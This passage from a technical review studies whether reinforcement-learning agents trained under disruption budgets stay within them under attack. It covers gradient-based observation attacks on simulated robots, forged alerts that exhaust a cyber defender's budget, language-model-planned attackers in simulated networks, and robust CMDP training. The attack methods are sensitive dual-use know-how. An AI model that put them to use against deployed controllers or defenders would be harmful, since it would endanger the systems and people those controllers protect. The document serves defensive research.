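A policy may still stay within budget in a changed environment if it is cautious or general enough. The simplest case is when the budget has slack. With a budget of 60, the best policy in the alert example uses only 50 units, so it could handle ten forged alerts per episode without its average exceeding the limit. No tempting policy exists in that case, and Lemma 2 does not apply.

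A designer can also create slack by training against a lower limit. The policy from the previous section with a 5% violation rate isolates 14 times on average and gives up 30 units of value. Six forged strong alerts per episode raise its average to the full budget of 20 and its violation rate to about 43%. Such a margin protects against simulator errors and minor attacks, but an attacker can use it up by forging more alerts.

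The budget also holds if the attacker cannot make the system take disruptive actions more often. A system that reinstalls machines on a fixed schedule causes the same disruption in any environment, though it ignores every alert. An agent could instead act only on evidence that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from a sensor the attacker does not control. The attacker would then have to carry out real intrusions to use up the budget, which takes more effort than running scans.

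Without such evidence, guaranteeing the budget in every possible environment greatly reduces the policy's value. If the agent in the alert example doesn't count its isolations, an attacker could show it the alert most likely to make it isolate at all 500 steps. To keep the average at 20 or below, the agent must therefore never isolate with a probability above 20/500 = 4%. Isolating after 4% of all alerts has a value of 0.04 × 700 = 28, compared with 550 for the optimal policy in the training environment. If the agent or an outside component counts isolations, the agent can isolate with a much higher probability and stop at the limit, although the attacker may then try to exhaust the budget.

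There is evidence that some policies generalise. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) trained defenders that represent the network as a graph for the second CAGE challenge. A defender trained against both scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, did slightly better against Meander than one trained against Meander alone, which suggests that varied training can produce a stronger policy. An older defender, which identifies the attacker and then switches to a specialist policy, did very badly against a slowed-down Meander because it mistook the attacker for B-line.

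*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained robot policies in many randomly varied simulators and added an extra cost wherever the simulators predicted different outcomes. These policies stayed within their cost limits on a real race car, a real four-legged robot and six simulated tasks with altered physics. Policies trained the same way without the extra cost met the limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both robots. A well-chosen extra cost can therefore be enough to handle a random shift. Tangri and Calliess, who compared Dejavu with SPiDR, note that the size of the extra cost had to suit each target environment. A robot designer can set it by estimating how much the real physics may differ from the simulator, but a network defender would have to estimate how far an attacker is willing to go.

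Generalisation also does not help against forged alerts. A policy that has learned to isolate machines after strong alerts, and does so reliably even on machines and networks that were not in its training environment, will also isolate machines when those alerts are forged.

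## Attack experiments on simulated robots

The most direct evidence on how Lagrangian-trained policies behave under attack comes from robot control, not network defence. Liu and colleagues, who proved that the optimal policy uses its whole budget, also trained policies for simulated robots, froze them and attacked them. This work was released in 2022 and published in 2023, and two other groups ran similar tests in 2026. In all these experiments, the attacker slightly alters the numbers the policy receives as its observation, without changing the robot or its surroundings.

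### Two attacks on what the robot observes

Liu and colleagues tested a car, a drone and a four-legged robot called Ant, each in two tasks. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs costs when it crosses a boundary or breaks a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a large circle and incurs costs outside a safe strip that is narrower than the circle. In both tasks, a robot can therefore earn more reward by violating the constraints. The researchers trained the policies using PPO-Lagrangian with a PID-controlled multiplier and a cost limit of 5. Each result is an average over five training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

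At every step, the attacker may change each number in the observation by at most ε, which is 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and Ant. The *maximum-cost attack* uses the policy's cost value function Q_c(s, a), an estimate of the total future cost if the robot takes action a in state s. The attacker picks the false observation s̃ that solves

maximise E[ Q_c(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(· | s̃), subject to |s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every number i.

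Q_c still takes the true state s as input because the action takes effect in that state. The *maximum-reward attack* replaces Q_c with the reward value function Q_r. In both attacks, the attacker follows the gradient back through the value function and the policy, which takes less than 10 milliseconds per step. The attacker needs a copy of the policy and its value functions to do this.

The maximum-reward attack is hard to notice, partly because a rise in reward seldom alarms an operator. Operators can also easily measure speed and progress continuously, but they may not detect a safety violation until a robot hits something.

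The table gives the mean cost per episode, with the mean reward in brackets.

| Task | No attack | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 (561) | 184 (625) | 184 (625) |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 (346) | 79 (340) | 79 (359) |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 (703) | 66 (693) | 121 (714) |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 (447) | 39 (248) | 89 (296) |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 (707) | 24 (153) | 20 (122) |
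| Ant-Circle | 4.5 (187) | 67 (186) | 81 (232) |

In Car-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised the mean cost from 0.16 to 184 in episodes of 200 steps, and the reward from 561 to 625. The standard deviation of the cost was below 1, so practically every episode was far over the limit. The attack also raised the reward in Drone-Run, Ant-Run and Ant-Circle. But in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle the reward fell sharply, and an operator monitoring it would have noticed.

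Surprisingly, the maximum-reward attack caused much more cost than the maximum-cost attack in three tasks. This is probably because both attacks rely on estimated value functions, and a policy that seldom incurs costs provides few examples for estimating Q_c. Liu and colleagues think the strength of each attack depends heavily on the quality of these estimates.

An attack that lowered the reward did almost no harm to safety. In the four tasks where the researchers tried it, the mean cost was at most 1.2, because a robot that moves slowly stays within its speed limit. Random noise of the same size as the attacks did more harm, raising the mean cost above 5 in four of the six tasks. A noisy sensor alone could therefore cause these policies to exceed their budget.

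Two other methods shared PPO-Lagrangian's weakness. In the two car tasks, the two attacks raised the cost of policies trained with FOCOPS, another method for constrained problems, from 0 to between 25 and 49. Policies from SAC-Lagrangian, which uses an entropy bonus to reward randomness in the agent's choices, also failed. The setting with the strongest preference for randomness had the highest costs under the maximum-cost attack, so the bonus may help stabilize training but did not protect the trained policies.

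### Training under attack

Liu and colleagues then trained new policies with an attacker present. The training loop stayed the same, except that the attacker corrupted every observation while the robot collected episodes. The measured costs therefore included the effects of the attack, and the multiplier rose until the policy met the budget despite them. The perturbations started small and grew to full size, because a strong attacker at the start can keep the policy from exploring.

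The next table covers policies trained against the maximum-cost attack.

| Task | Reward without attack (ordinary training) | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 506 (561) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 263 (346) | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 615 (703) | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 270 (447) | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 310 (707) | 0.9 | 11.2 |
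| Ant-Circle | 122 (187) | 1.9 | 9.0 |

In Car-Run, adversarial training removed nearly all of the cost and reduced the reward by about a tenth. The reward fell much more in the Circle tasks, where the drone lost more than half of it. The policies met the cost limit of 5 in every task under the attack they had trained against, but exceeded it in five of the six tasks under the maximum-reward attack. Policies trained against the maximum-reward attack transferred better, exceeding the limit in only three of the twelve combinations of task and attack, and never by more than 2 units.

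These failures don't contradict the researchers' proof that a policy which meets its budget under the maximum-cost attack meets it under every attack of the same size. The proof concerns the strongest possible attacker, which the attacker in training only approximates, using estimated value functions and a limited number of gradient steps. A designer has no easy way to find out how much stronger the real worst case is.

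The averages also hide some bad episodes. In Drone-Run, the maximum-cost attack produced a mean cost of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 6.5. Costs can't be negative, so a spread that wide means some episodes had costs above 5.

### Newer attacks in 2026

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, repeated the maximum-cost attack on ball and car robots, with ten random seeds. In Car-Run, it raised the mean cost of an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policy from 0 to 282 and the reward from 814 to 882, much as in the original experiment. They also built an attacker whose false observations can change only gradually between steps, so that the errors push the robot in a consistent direction. In the two ball tasks, policies trained against the maximum-cost attack had costs of 9 and 5 under that attack, but 25 and 29 under the new one. In the car tasks, their costs stayed below 3.

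Xu and colleagues' defence reduced the two ball costs to 4 and 2, but it did worse than ordinary adversarial training against the older maximum-cost attack in all four tasks. Each defence was generally the best against the attack it was designed for.

The 2022 attacks relied on the policy's value functions, which a real attacker would rarely have. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with no access to the policy. It had only 20 recordings of safe episodes and its own copy of the task environment. From these it learned to predict the robot's next observation, to tell the safe policy's typical states from those of a less careful learner, and to imitate a policy for the task. It then chose false observations that moved its imitation towards states untypical of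 the safe policy, and sent the same observations to the real policy.

With perturbations of 0.2, this attacker raised the mean cost in Car-Run from 0.1 to 257 in episodes of 300 steps. At 0.05, it raised the cost to only 1.9, less than random noise did. Inside knowledge therefore seems to matter most when the attacker can make only small changes. Recordings of another safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the policy under attack.

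In Drone-Circle, larger perturbations kept raising the cost per step, but beyond a certain size the total cost per episode fell because up to 94% of episodes ended early. Early endings may also explain why Drone-Circle has the lowest attack costs in the 2022 results even though its reward collapsed.

Fan and colleagues used policies released by the 2022 team, including the defended ones. At perturbations of 0.1, adversarial training only reduced the cost in Car-Circle from 97 to about 66. In Drone-Run, the adversarially trained policies had costs of 108 and 210, compared with 66 for the undefended one. The test was harsh, because the perturbations were nominally two to four times as large as those in training, and it included only one policy per defence. Another defence reduced the cost in every task by penalising the policy for changing its action when its observation is corrupted. One version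 cut the cost in Car-Circle from 97 to below 1. The 2022 experiments had found this kind of penalty much less reliable than adversarial training, so the ranking of defences depends on the attack.

Caution also helped. Some car policies drove more slowly than necessary and earned 7% to 15% less reward, but they had no constraint cost at perturbations up to 0.1, even against attackers who could use the policy's gradients.

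The team also attacked a small wheeled robot running a PPO-Lagrangian policy on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, but in none of the runs with random noise of the same size or without interference. The attack altered the numbers that the robot's software had extracted from the camera image, so an attacker would need to have already compromised that software.

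### Changing the dynamics instead

When an intruder changes tactics, the transition function changes as well as the observations. The robot experiments closest to this alter the robot's body. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, trained policies on one simulated body and tested them on others. They changed the length of a pole by up to 25%, the length of a walker's torso by up to two thirds, and the density of a four-legged robot's torso by up to half. They used five tasks with five training runs each, and set a budget of 100 units in episodes of 1,000 steps.

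Ordinary Lagrangian policies met the budget in 62% of these tests. With *optimal transport perturbations*, the share rose to 92% and the average cost fell by about 70%, with no loss of average reward across the tests. In this method, after the robot moves from state s to state s′, a small network stretches or shrinks the recorded move, by about 2% on average in each coordinate, so that it ends in a state with a higher expected future cost. The cost value function is trained on the altered moves, which makes the policy more conservative, but the robot never makes these moves itself. Another network alters moves in the same way to lower the expected reward.

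The main experiments used CRPO, an algorithm that lowers cost when the policy is over budget and raises reward otherwise. The share of tests within budget rose from 51% to 87%. Training on many different bodies with the same algorithm kept 76% of tests within budget when training varied the same property as the tests, but only 55% when it varied another property, such as friction instead of torso length. A robot's designer may know which properties will vary, but an intruder can choose one that the designer left fixed.

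The altered bodies were not chosen to harm the policy, but Bossens (2023) trained the policy against an adversary. In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the adversary sets the probabilities of the next state and learns to lower the policy's reward minus λ times its cost. A separate multiplier keeps these probabilities close to those estimated from data. The adversary starts from the estimated dynamics and gradually makes the task harder.

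The tests used a stock-ordering problem and small grid worlds instead of robots, with 20 training runs per method. The score was the reward minus 500 for each unit of cost above the budget. Training with the adversary scored higher than ordinary Lagrangian training in all five tests, for example −77 against −134 in one grid, but in three of them the gap was no larger than the statistical uncertainty. In the stock problem, a method that calculated the worst case directly scored +32, compared with −3,059 for training with the adversary. In one of the grids, two versions of that direct method stayed within the budget but never found a path to the goal, similar to a response agent that stays within its budget by ignoring intrusions.

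### From robots to response agents

A false observation given to a robot closely resembles a forged or hidden alert, because in both cases the policy reacts to something untrue and its action has real effects. The size of the change has no direct counterpart in CAGE Challenge 4, where the evidence about a machine consists of yes-or-no flags and an attacker can't raise a flag by 0.05. The natural limit on an attack there is the number of flags the attacker can change, and the robot results give no estimate of how much disruption one changed flag would cause.

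An attacker with a copy of the policy could find the best flags to change without using gradients. The agent that watches three subnets has at most 96 machine flags, so there are 4,656 ways to change one or two of them, and the attacker could try them all. Carrying out the attack is harder than in the robot experiments, where the attacker could directly alter every number at every step. An intruder has to do something on a machine to raise that machine's flag, and may not be able to reach most machines.

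An attacker also has less need for a value function against a response agent than against a robot. A robot's cost depends on where its movements lead, so its attacker has to estimate future costs. A response agent incurs a known cost each time it reinstalls a machine with the Restore action, so its attacker only has to find out which alerts lead to a Restore. An intruder could learn this by watching which machines go offline. Practising on a defender trained in a public simulator might work too, since recordings of other policies worked well against the robots.

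Adversarial training carries over to cyber response in principle, since a designer can forge alerts in the simulator. But a robot can protect itself by driving more slowly or staying further from a boundary and still do most of its task, while a response agent faced with forged alerts that look exactly like real ones can reduce its disruption only by also ignoring some real intrusions.

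## Budget experiments in simulated network defence

Silva's June 2026 study of CAGE Challenge 4 is the closest test of a trained disruption budget in network defence. He trained teams of five response agents with Lagrange multipliers, counted their disruption in each episode, then changed the network or the attacker with the policies frozen. His most compliant defender exceeded the downtime budget in 0.3% of episodes, and never on unfamiliar networks, but it scored slightly worse than a defender that does nothing. In the test with a learning attacker, Silva reported only the defenders' rewards, not their disruption.

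### The two constrained defenders

C-MAPPO-GAT, the simpler of Silva's two constrained defenders, is based on MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams of agents. During training, one neural network estimates future reward from the observations of all five agents, but each agent chooses its actions using only its own observation. A graph attention network (GAT) treats an observation as a graph of machines and subnets, and learns how much weight each node should give its neighbours.

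C-MAPPO-GAT has one multiplier for each of its three per-episode budgets: 50 Restores, 10 Restores without a visible alert, and 20 firewall changes. Each multiplier changes by the usual rule after every batch of episodes, with a step size of 0.01.

As a hard fallback, the software blocks any further defender action that counts towards a budget once the episode has used up that budget. The count can still overshoot slightly because five agents act at once. For example, after 49 Restores, all five agents can order another and take the total to 54.

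ACD³-GAT, the fuller design, has the same multipliers and fallback. Its policy also receives the remaining budgets and a running summary of past observations, which is meant to capture the attacker's behaviour. Before each action, a screening step estimates how far a compromise could spread through the graph if the action went ahead, and may substitute another action. A further term is supposed to make training concentrate on the episodes with the worst returns, but the printed formula does the reverse. With batches of eight episodes, it multiplies the reward advantages in the single worst episode by 0.9.

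Silva compared these two with eight learners trained on reward alone and three defenders that do not learn, all against the default scripted attacker. The main comparison uses three random seeds with 200 episodes each. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Defender | Episodes (seeds) | Mean return | Mean Restores | Over downtime budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep (never acts) | 140 (3) | −6,792 | 0 | 0% |
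| Random actions | 140 (3) | −5,149 | 426.1 | 100% |
| Simple alert rule | 140 (3) | −8,124 | 115.9 | 100% |
| Independent PPO agents | 600 (3) | −4,254 | 314.4 | 100% |
| MAPPO without a graph | 200 (1) | −3,937 | 316.2 | 100% |
| MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −3,979 | 355.4 | 100% |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 600 (3) | −6,992 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| ACD³-GAT | 600 (3) | −8,144 | 48.2 | 13.8% |

All eight reward-only learners exceeded the downtime budget in every episode, with means from 311 to 430 Restores. C-MAPPO-GAT exceeded it in two of 600 episodes, which is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1.2%. ACD³-GAT averaged 48.2 Restores, which would satisfy an average budget of 50, but it exceeded the episode budget in about one episode in seven. Two further runs of 300 episodes for each of the three graph-based defenders gave nearly the same violation rates: 100% for MAPPO-GAT, 0.7% for C-MAPPO-GAT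 and 14.3% for ACD³-GAT.

### Worse than doing nothing

C-MAPPO-GAT's mean return is 200 points below Sleep's. Judging by how far the worst tenth of episodes fell below the mean, that gap could be due to chance. ACD³-GAT's return is 1,352 points below Sleep's, which is too large a gap to be due to chance.

Silva argues that accepting lower reward is necessary, because an organisation could not deploy a policy that always exceeds its budgets. This is a fair objection to the reward-only learners but not to Sleep, which meets all three budgets perfectly and scores higher than either constrained defender. Silva also credits the constraints with removing catastrophic episodes (which he defines as those with a very high average number of alerts) from C-MAPPO-GAT's results, but Sleep had none either.

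Blocked traffic may explain why acting was worse than waiting. Silva blames the alert rule's poor score on its Restores, but the random defender ordered nearly four times as many and scored almost 3,000 points better. The alert rule also blocks traffic when network alerts persist, and the team loses reward while employees cannot reach services. The fallback could make this worse for the constrained defenders, because reopening a zone counts as a firewall change, and defenders that have used up their 20 changes cannot undo a block for the rest of the episode.

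### Learned penalty or hard fallback

Silva applied the multipliers and the fallback together, so the low violation rates cannot be attributed to Lagrangian training alone. His update rule suggests that the downtime multiplier had very little effect. Without the fallback, a batch averaging 355 Restores would raise the multiplier by 0.01 × (355 − 50) = 3.05. With the fallback active during training, as in Silva's training algorithm for ACD³-GAT, no episode can count more than 54 Restores, so a batch can raise the multiplier by at most 0.01 × (54 − 50) = 0.04. The multiplier starts at zero and a run of 200 episodes has 25 batches of eight, so it can reach at most 1. At that value, it would double the simulator's existing one-point penalty for each Restore.

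ACD³-GAT's results fit this account. If no episode had more than 54 Restores, a mean of 48.2 and a violation rate of 13.8% imply that the episodes within budget averaged at least 47. The policy would then be reaching or nearly reaching the limit in most episodes, and a violation would mean only that several agents ordered a Restore at the same moment. If some episodes instead went far beyond 54, the fallback did not work as described. Silva does not give the distribution of costs, which would show which explanation is correct.

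A team that relies on the fallback may also run out of budget early. At the random defender's rate, 50 Restores last about 59 steps. The attacker would then have more than 440 steps in which no agent could reinstall a machine.

C-MAPPO-GAT is harder to explain, because its mean of 15.5 is far below 50. The false-alarm budget may be responsible, since after ten Restores without a visible alert, the fallback lets an agent reinstall a machine only when it can see an alert. This policy is probably far from the constrained optimum, which would use the whole budget if further Restores raised the reward. Silva lists separate tests of the penalty and the fallback as future work.

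### Orders and completed reinstallations

Silva's totals probably overstate how many machines the agents reinstalled. He counts every reinstall order an agent submits, but the simulator discards orders submitted while the agent is busy. His agents use the standard observation, which has no flag to indicate that an agent is busy.

The random defender's total of 426 can hardly be a count of completed reinstallations. A Restore takes five steps, so 426 of them would fill 2,130 of the 2,500 steps that five agents have in an episode, or 85%. Agents that choose at random among nine types of action cannot spend that much of their time on one type.

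Rice and colleagues measured how large the difference can be by testing H-MARL Expert, which is one of the two reference defenders for CAGE Challenge 4, along with KEEP. H-MARL Expert normally checks whether an agent is busy before sending an order. With that check switched off, the simulator executed exactly the same actions, but the team lost another 146 points per episode, one point for each discarded Restore.

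The reward-only learners may still have reinstalled more than 50 machines per episode, but probably not the six to nine times the budget that Silva infers. Discarded orders also count towards the fallback. An agent that repeats one Restore order for five steps uses five units of budget for a single reinstallation.

The audit's results can also be used to estimate how often well-trained defenders reinstall machines. In its tests against the default attacker, KEEP lost 187 points per episode. The one-point penalty for each Restore accounts for 41.4% of that loss, or about 78 Restores. H-MARL Expert lost about 40 fewer points to the penalty, so it made about 37 Restores. It was not given a disruption budget, but its average would still be within Silva's limit of 50, although the share of its episodes above 50 is unknown.

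Silva's learners trained for far less time, with runs of 200 episodes. According to a comment in KEEP's training code, training plateaus after about 2,000 updates of 25 episodes each, or 50,000 episodes. The benchmark covers the same number of episodes as Silva's training runs, so its figures seem to describe policies that were still learning. Two of the reward-only learners that ran for 100 episodes averaged 421 and 430 Restores, almost the same as the random defender. Their violations may be due as much to short training as to the lack of a budget.

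### The other two budgets

An episode must stay within all three budgets to satisfy Silva's limits, but his benchmark tables give violation rates only for downtime. He reports the rates for the other two budgets for a version of ACD³-GAT with an extra screen, which he tested in 100 episodes with one seed.

In this version, a separate neural network takes the last eight steps, including the proposed action, and predicts whether the episode will exceed a budget within the next 100 steps. The screen rejects an action if the predicted risk of exceeding the downtime budget is above 5%, or if the action would immediately exceed any budget. It replaces a rejected action with the alternative that ranks best on a list of risk criteria. On recorded episodes, the network almost perfectly distinguished histories that led to a downtime violation from those that did not.

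| Budget | Limit | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restores | 50 | 39.3 | 5.0% |
| Restores without a visible alert | 10 | not stated | 8.0% |
| Firewall changes | 20 | 105.2 | 31.0% |

The firewall figures imply that some episodes went far over budget. The 69% of episodes within budget had at most 20 changes each, so the others must have averaged at least 295, almost 15 times the limit.

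The ranking of alternatives may be the cause. It first checks whether an action would leave any count above its limit. If several agents change the firewall at once and take the count past 20, every later action fails this check, even Sleep. The ranking then depends mainly on the predicted risk of violations, starting with downtime, and last on the action's immediate cost, so it does not prevent further firewall changes.

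Predicting one kind of disruption accurately therefore did not keep another under control. The screened defender's mean return was −7,331, still below Sleep's.

### Unfamiliar networks and a learning attacker

Silva ran two tests of the frozen policies under conditions that were not in their training. In the first, he changed the network layouts and the number of machines but kept the same scripted attacker.

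C-MAPPO-GAT stayed within the downtime budget in every episode, with a mean of 14.9 Restores. MAPPO-GAT and the independent PPO agents exceeded it in every episode, with means of 346 and 224. MAPPO-GAT's return was −3,517, close to its −3,548 on familiar layouts, so its reward did not reflect how much disruption it caused. Silva left out ACD³-GAT because the part of its network that selects targets depends on the layout.

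Silva reports 120 episodes for this test. He describes two seeds with 20 episodes each, which suggests 40 per defender. Seeing no violations in 40 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to 7%. The layout change was also random rather than designed to provoke Restores.

In the second test, an attacker trained with PPO for 20 updates against each frozen defender. Silva compared each defender's return with its return at the attacker's first update.

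| Defender | Largest fall in return | Change by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-GAT | 1,147 | −835 |
| C-MAPPO-GAT | 476 | −8 |
| ACD³-GAT | 541 | +680 |

Silva concludes that the constrained defenders degraded less, but they also started from lower returns. If MAPPO-GAT started near its benchmark return of −3,979, its worst result was about −5,100, still well above C-MAPPO-GAT's ordinary return. ACD³-GAT finished 680 points better against an attacker that had been training against it, so either the attacker learned little or the measurements were very noisy.

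The test used one seed per defender, which Rice and colleagues show can be unreliable. When they retrained KEEP with three seeds, its mean scores ranged from −190 to −317. They attribute 88.9% of the variance between KEEP's episodes to its own random choices of action, which the standard evaluation does not hold fixed.

Silva does not report Restores, false alarms or firewall changes for this test, so the results cannot show whether the trained budgets held. Even those counts would mainly have tested the fallback, which caps the counted Restores at 54 whatever the attacker does. To test what the policy had learned, an experimenter would have to switch off the fallback after training and reward the attacker for each Restore it provoked.

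Silva also collected episodes under other attacker labels, but these attackers came from the same scripted family with different random seeds. He does not count these episodes as evidence about unseen attackers. He leaves tests with genuinely different attackers and changed mission schedules to later work.

### Trident and other stronger attackers

A PPO attacker with 20 updates may be a weak opponent. *Trident*, from August 2026, compares a plain PPO attacker with one controlled by a program that language models write. One model summarises the logs of earlier attacks, another plans a strategy, and a third turns the plan into Python code, which controls the attacker for a whole episode against a frozen defender. Training changes only the planner, a 7-billion-parameter model, and rewards it for progress such as gaining full control of machines. The attacker cannot read the simulator's hidden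 state.

The table gives the mean return of four CAGE Challenge 4 defenders. The researchers trained a separate planner against each one.

| Defender | Default attacker | Plain PPO attacker | Trident attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-network defender | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Second hierarchical defender | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Independent PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

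The defenders' returns fell by 628% on average against Trident's attacker and by 36% against the plain PPO attacker. The second hierarchical defender did better against the PPO attacker than against the default scripted attacker. A defender that withstands one learned attacker may therefore still be vulnerable to another. The percentages are large partly because three of the four defenders lost little to the default attacker.

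The advantage of Trident's attacker over the plain PPO attacker did not hold in every simulator. In CyberWheel, which has a single defending agent, the defender's return was 4,575 against the default attacker, 36 against Trident's attacker and −66 against the plain PPO attacker.

Training the planner made a large difference in CAGE Challenge 4. The untrained model reduced returns by 183%, and GPT-4o, an older and larger model, reduced them by 49%. One of the trained attacker's programs prioritized machines it already controlled, whereas the default attacker treats all machines alike.

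Much simpler changes to the attacker can also greatly increase a defender's loss. Rice and colleagues edited the default attacker's probability table by hand, without any search or language model. The edited attacker gains full control of machines faster, returns more often to the machines it controls, and spends more of its time sabotaging them. Against it, the losses of H-MARL Expert and KEEP both rose to about six times their usual levels. For H-MARL Expert, the increase was almost as large as with Trident's attacker.

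The Trident results include returns but no counts of disruption. A CAGE Challenge 4 return combines employees' lost work, the services they cannot reach, the attacker's successful sabotage and the one-point penalty for Restores. Five agents can complete at most about 500 Restores in an episode, so most of the graph-network defender's loss of 2,084 points must have come from something else, unless it sent many orders to busy agents. But the return is equally consistent with a defender that stopped reinstalling machines and one that reinstalled them continuously. Trident's attackers also received no reward for provoking disruptive responses, so an attacker trained to do so might behave quite differently.

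### Changing the attacker or the network in CAGE 2

Changing the attacker appears to hurt defenders less in tests in the second CAGE challenge. The defenders in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (June 2025) kept reasonable scores against a scripted attacker they had not trained against.

Changing how the network was represented caused much larger failures. The June study shuffled the order in which machines appeared in the defender's observation, without changing the network itself. Over 100 steps, a strong PPO defender's score fell from −13 to −699 against B-line and from −16 to −521 against Meander. The defender had apparently learned responses to particular positions in the list. A defender that represented the network as a graph scored exactly the same after the shuffle.

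A single agent acts once per step, so Restores can account for at most 100 points of either loss. Most of each loss was damage that the defender failed to prevent. The study reports only rewards, so it does not show how often the defender used Restore.

### Priorities trained into a policy

In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (October 2026), Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues measured behaviour as well as reward. They modified the second CAGE challenge so that the ordinary reward ignored three important servers, then tried to make defenders protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those servers. Their alignment score is the share of steps in which the agent's action serves the chosen priority.

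One method added a bonus for such actions to the training reward. With a large bonus, defenders took a suitable action in 89% to 94% of steps against an attacker that wandered through the network. They did so in 97% to 98% of steps against three more direct attackers that had not appeared in training. Defenders trained on the ordinary reward scored zero in every case. A trained preference can therefore persist when the scripted attacker changes, which is some evidence that a learned restraint might too.

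The method worked less well on larger networks. The availability score fell from 89% with 16 machines to 6% with 46. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that objectives built in during training do not guarantee alignment at deployment. But they retrained the defenders for each network size, so this result shows that the larger task was harder to learn, not that a finished policy failed after deployment.

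Their preferred method, policy shaping, leaves the trained policy alone and mixes its action probabilities with those of a fixed rule:

π = (1 − α) π_trained + α π_priority

With α = 1, the agent followed the rule completely and took a suitable action in almost every step on all the networks, as expected from a rule that favours those actions. But when confidentiality was the priority, its ordinary reward was −3,648, compared with −588 for the trained policy and −3,199 for a defender that only monitored the network. An adaptive version, which uses the rule only while an attack is affecting a priority server, scored −970 and took a suitable action in 52% of steps.

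None of these measures is a disruption budget. Restoring a compromised priority server counts as a suitable action however often the agent does it, so an agent can score high on alignment while causing a great deal of downtime. The adaptive version also gives the attacker some control over the defender, because it switches modes depending on whether a priority server is under attack. An intruder who keeps one of these servers compromised can hold the agent in its protective mode while attacking the rest of the network.

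## Training against the worst environment in a set

A designer who expects the attacker to change the environment can list the environments the attacker might create and require the policy to stay within budget in all of them. This list is the *uncertainty set*, written 𝒫. The resulting problem is a *robust CMDP*:

maximise min_{P ∈ 𝒫} V_r(π, P) subject to max_{P ∈ 𝒫} V_c(π, P) ≤ d.

The policy's score is its expected reward in the environment where that reward is lowest, and the policy must stay within the budget in the environment where it causes the most disruption. These environments can differ. For an agent that isolates machines after alerts, reward is lowest on a quiet network, where there are few intrusions to stop, and disruption is highest during a flood of alerts.

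A policy that solves this problem keeps its average disruption within d in every environment in 𝒫, but it may exceed d in an environment that the designer left out.

### The price of robustness in the alert example

Suppose an attacker can raise the rate of strong alerts from 0.02 per step to 0.08 by forging 30 of them per episode. An episode then has up to 40 strong alerts and 40 weak ones. A *stationary* policy responds to each kind of alert with the same probability throughout the episode. If it isolates after a share x of strong alerts and a share y of weak ones, the robust budget requires 40x + 40y ≤ 20, and the value in normal times is 500x + 200y. Each unit of the budget is worth 12.5 points when reserved for strong alerts and 5 points when reserved for weak ones. The best stationary policy therefore isolates after half of the strong alerts and ignores the weak ones.

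The robust policy earns 250 points per episode both in normal times, when it isolates only 5 times, and during the attack, when it isolates 20 times. The ordinary optimal policy earns 550 in both cases, so the robust policy gives up 300 points per episode.

The price depends on how large an attack the designer allows for.

| Highest rate of strong alerts in the set | Share of strong alerts isolated | Share of weak alerts isolated | Isolations in normal times | Value in normal times |
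|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 25% | 20 | 550 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 12.5% | 15 | 525 |
| 0.04 | 100% | 0% | 10 | 500 |
| 0.08 | 50% | 0% | 5 | 250 |
| 0.16 | 25% | 0% | 2.5 | 125 |

The policy loses only 50 points by protecting against a doubling of strong alerts, because it can stop responding to weak alerts first. It loses another 250 by protecting against the next doubling.

The budget still limits only the average number of isolations per episode. At a rate of 0.08, the robust policy isolates with probability 0.04 at each step, as the ordinary optimal policy does in normal times. About 44% of episodes under attack therefore exceed 20 isolations.

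Much of the performance lost to robustness comes from the policy being stationary. An agent with memory that saw eight strong alerts in the first 100 steps instead of the usual two could conclude that something had changed and become more selective only then. Remembering the past doesn't help an agent that observes the full state in an ordinary CMDP, but it can in a robust one, as *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper still studies stationary policies, for simplicity.

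### Rectangular sets and coordinated attackers

Most robust methods assume that the uncertainty set is *(s, a)-rectangular*. The designer specifies a separate set of possible next-state distributions for each state and action, and the attacker may choose from each of these sets independently. A common choice is every distribution within a certain distance of the simulator's. The worst-case cost of a policy then follows from a step-by-step calculation:

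V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ max_{p ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′) ].

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) lets the transitions change at every step and restates the standard result that, with this structure, the worst case for a fixed policy still uses the same transitions throughout. The guarantee therefore also covers an attacker who switches tactics mid-episode, as long as each choice stays within the set.

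However, a real attacker's tactics connect its behavior across many states. The two scripted attackers in the second CAGE challenge, B-line and Meander, each determine what happens in every state of the network, so a set containing just these two is not rectangular. The smallest rectangular set that includes both also contains every hybrid that acts like B-line in some states and like Meander in others. A skilled intruder might behave like one of these hybrids, so the extra caution may be justified.

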